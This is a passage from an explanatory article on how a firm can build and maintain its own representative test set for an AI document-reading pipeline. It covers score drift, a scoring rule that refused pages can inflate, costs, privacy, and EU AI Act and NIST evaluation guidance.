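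The accounting firm could label 50 random new pages each month, use the latest eight months as the final set, and move older pages to the development set. This would keep 400 current pages in reserve for a few hours' work a month. However, the combined score would react slowly. If B's accuracy dropped by 9 points in one month, the eight-month score would fall by only about 1 point. That month's 50 pages would not show the drop clearly either, because their standard error is nearly 6 points. Changes in the mix of pages are easier to detect, because a clerk can tell a scan from a digital file at a glance. If the share of phone photographs doubles, the firm has a reason to label more of them immediately.

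Fresh pages protect against lucky scores, but the scoring rule can still reward something the firm doesn't want. Suppose the score counts only the pages that B accepts, and the engineer lets B refuse difficult ones. B now refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly pages and reads 88% of the rest correctly. Its score has risen by 8.6 points, but the number of pages it reads correctly has fallen from 7,940 to 7,040. That may still be a good trade, since a refused page goes to a clerk and a misread one may go unnoticed. Because the score leaves out refused pages, the firm has to count them separately and decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

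As a last check, the firm can run a live experiment, sending a random half of its incoming documents to the new version and comparing clerks' corrections and suppliers' complaints across the two versions. The experiment captures effects that the test set leaves out, such as clerks trusting a tidy screen too much, but these measures miss errors that nobody notices. GitHub's team cut false alarms by 95% on its offline data while staying within its limit on missed credentials. The team treated this result as enough evidence to begin a live experiment, not as a forecast of performance in use.

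### Costs and objections

Labelling is the most obvious expense. At five minutes a page, 400 pages take the bookkeeper about 33 hours, and a hospital would pay far more for a specialist's time. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says ready-made benchmarks may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. They are a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist. For a final choice, the firm can begin by labelling 50 or 100 of its own pages and stop there if one pipeline is clearly ahead, as long as it allows for the extra chance of a lucky result each time it checks the scores.

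Privacy can be a harder limit. Real invoices contain names, bank details and sometimes medical information, and the firm may have no right to keep them for testing or to send them to every vendor it is considering. Blacking out the names helps, but it also changes the image the document reader processes. Leaving out people who object can make the test set less representative, because they may differ from the rest. Pages sent to an outside vendor may also end up in its training data unless the contract forbids it, which would contaminate the firm's private test.

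The firm's current system affects which inputs appear in its logs. If the upload page rejects blurred photographs, the log contains none, and the test can't measure whether a pipeline could read them. Staff who have learnt that the contract search can't handle amendments stop asking about them. No method of sampling the log can recover these missing inputs, but the firm can record rejected uploads, ask staff what they have given up trying, and remove the restrictions for a small random share of users.

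Nobody else uses the firm's test set, so the firm can't compare its 79% with a vendor's published figure or with another firm's. Its own scores also stop being comparable when the pages change. To tell whether B has improved or the mail has become easier, the firm has to run the old version on the new pages, and the vendor may have withdrawn it by then. A public benchmark is still useful for finding faults in the set-up. If a vendor reports 90% on a public test and the firm gets 70% on the same test with the same model, the firm has probably made an installation mistake or used different settings from the vendor's.

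### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act legally requires representative test data for "high-risk" systems. Under the current text of *Article 10*, as published by the European Commission, data for training, validation and testing must be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must have suitable statistical properties, including for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used, and must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting as far as the purpose requires. Providers must identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them. They can meet these criteria with a combination of datasets.

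artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, which adds the Act's definitions to the text, explains that testing data serve for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's expected performance before it goes on the market or into service. One of the Act's recitals, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends the quality criteria to the labels.

Article 10 sets no minimum number of inputs and doesn't define "sufficiently". It doesn't forbid public benchmarks, but a provider would struggle to show that a set of clean digital pages reflects a setting where most pages are scans. For systems built without training AI models, the criteria apply only to the test data. The article doesn't specify how this applies to a pipeline that a firm assembles from models trained by others.

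These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them from the original date of 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI in products that already fall under EU safety law from 2 August 2028. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that these dates cover the part of the Act that contains Article 10. A pipeline that reads suppliers' invoices is unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that sorts job applications probably would. Its provider may need data on, say, applicants' ethnicity or health to check whether it treats groups equally. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Omnibus gives more room to process such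 data to detect and correct bias.

NIST's guidance is voluntary, and much of it is still in draft. NIST AI 800-2, which appeared in January 2026 and was open for comments until 31 March, covers automated benchmark tests of language models. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, built on it in July with *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network advises evaluators to define why they are testing and what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark, and to record whether the benchmark measures that directly or is only related to it. It also recommends making the test as similar to the conditions of use as is practical, and checking automatic scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It warns that deciding to automate can lead evaluators to test whatever is easy to score automatically. The document does not explain how to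 build your own test set.

A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), comes closer to that. It sets out a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments around their own goals. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests". The comment period ended on 6 October 2026, so the details may still change.
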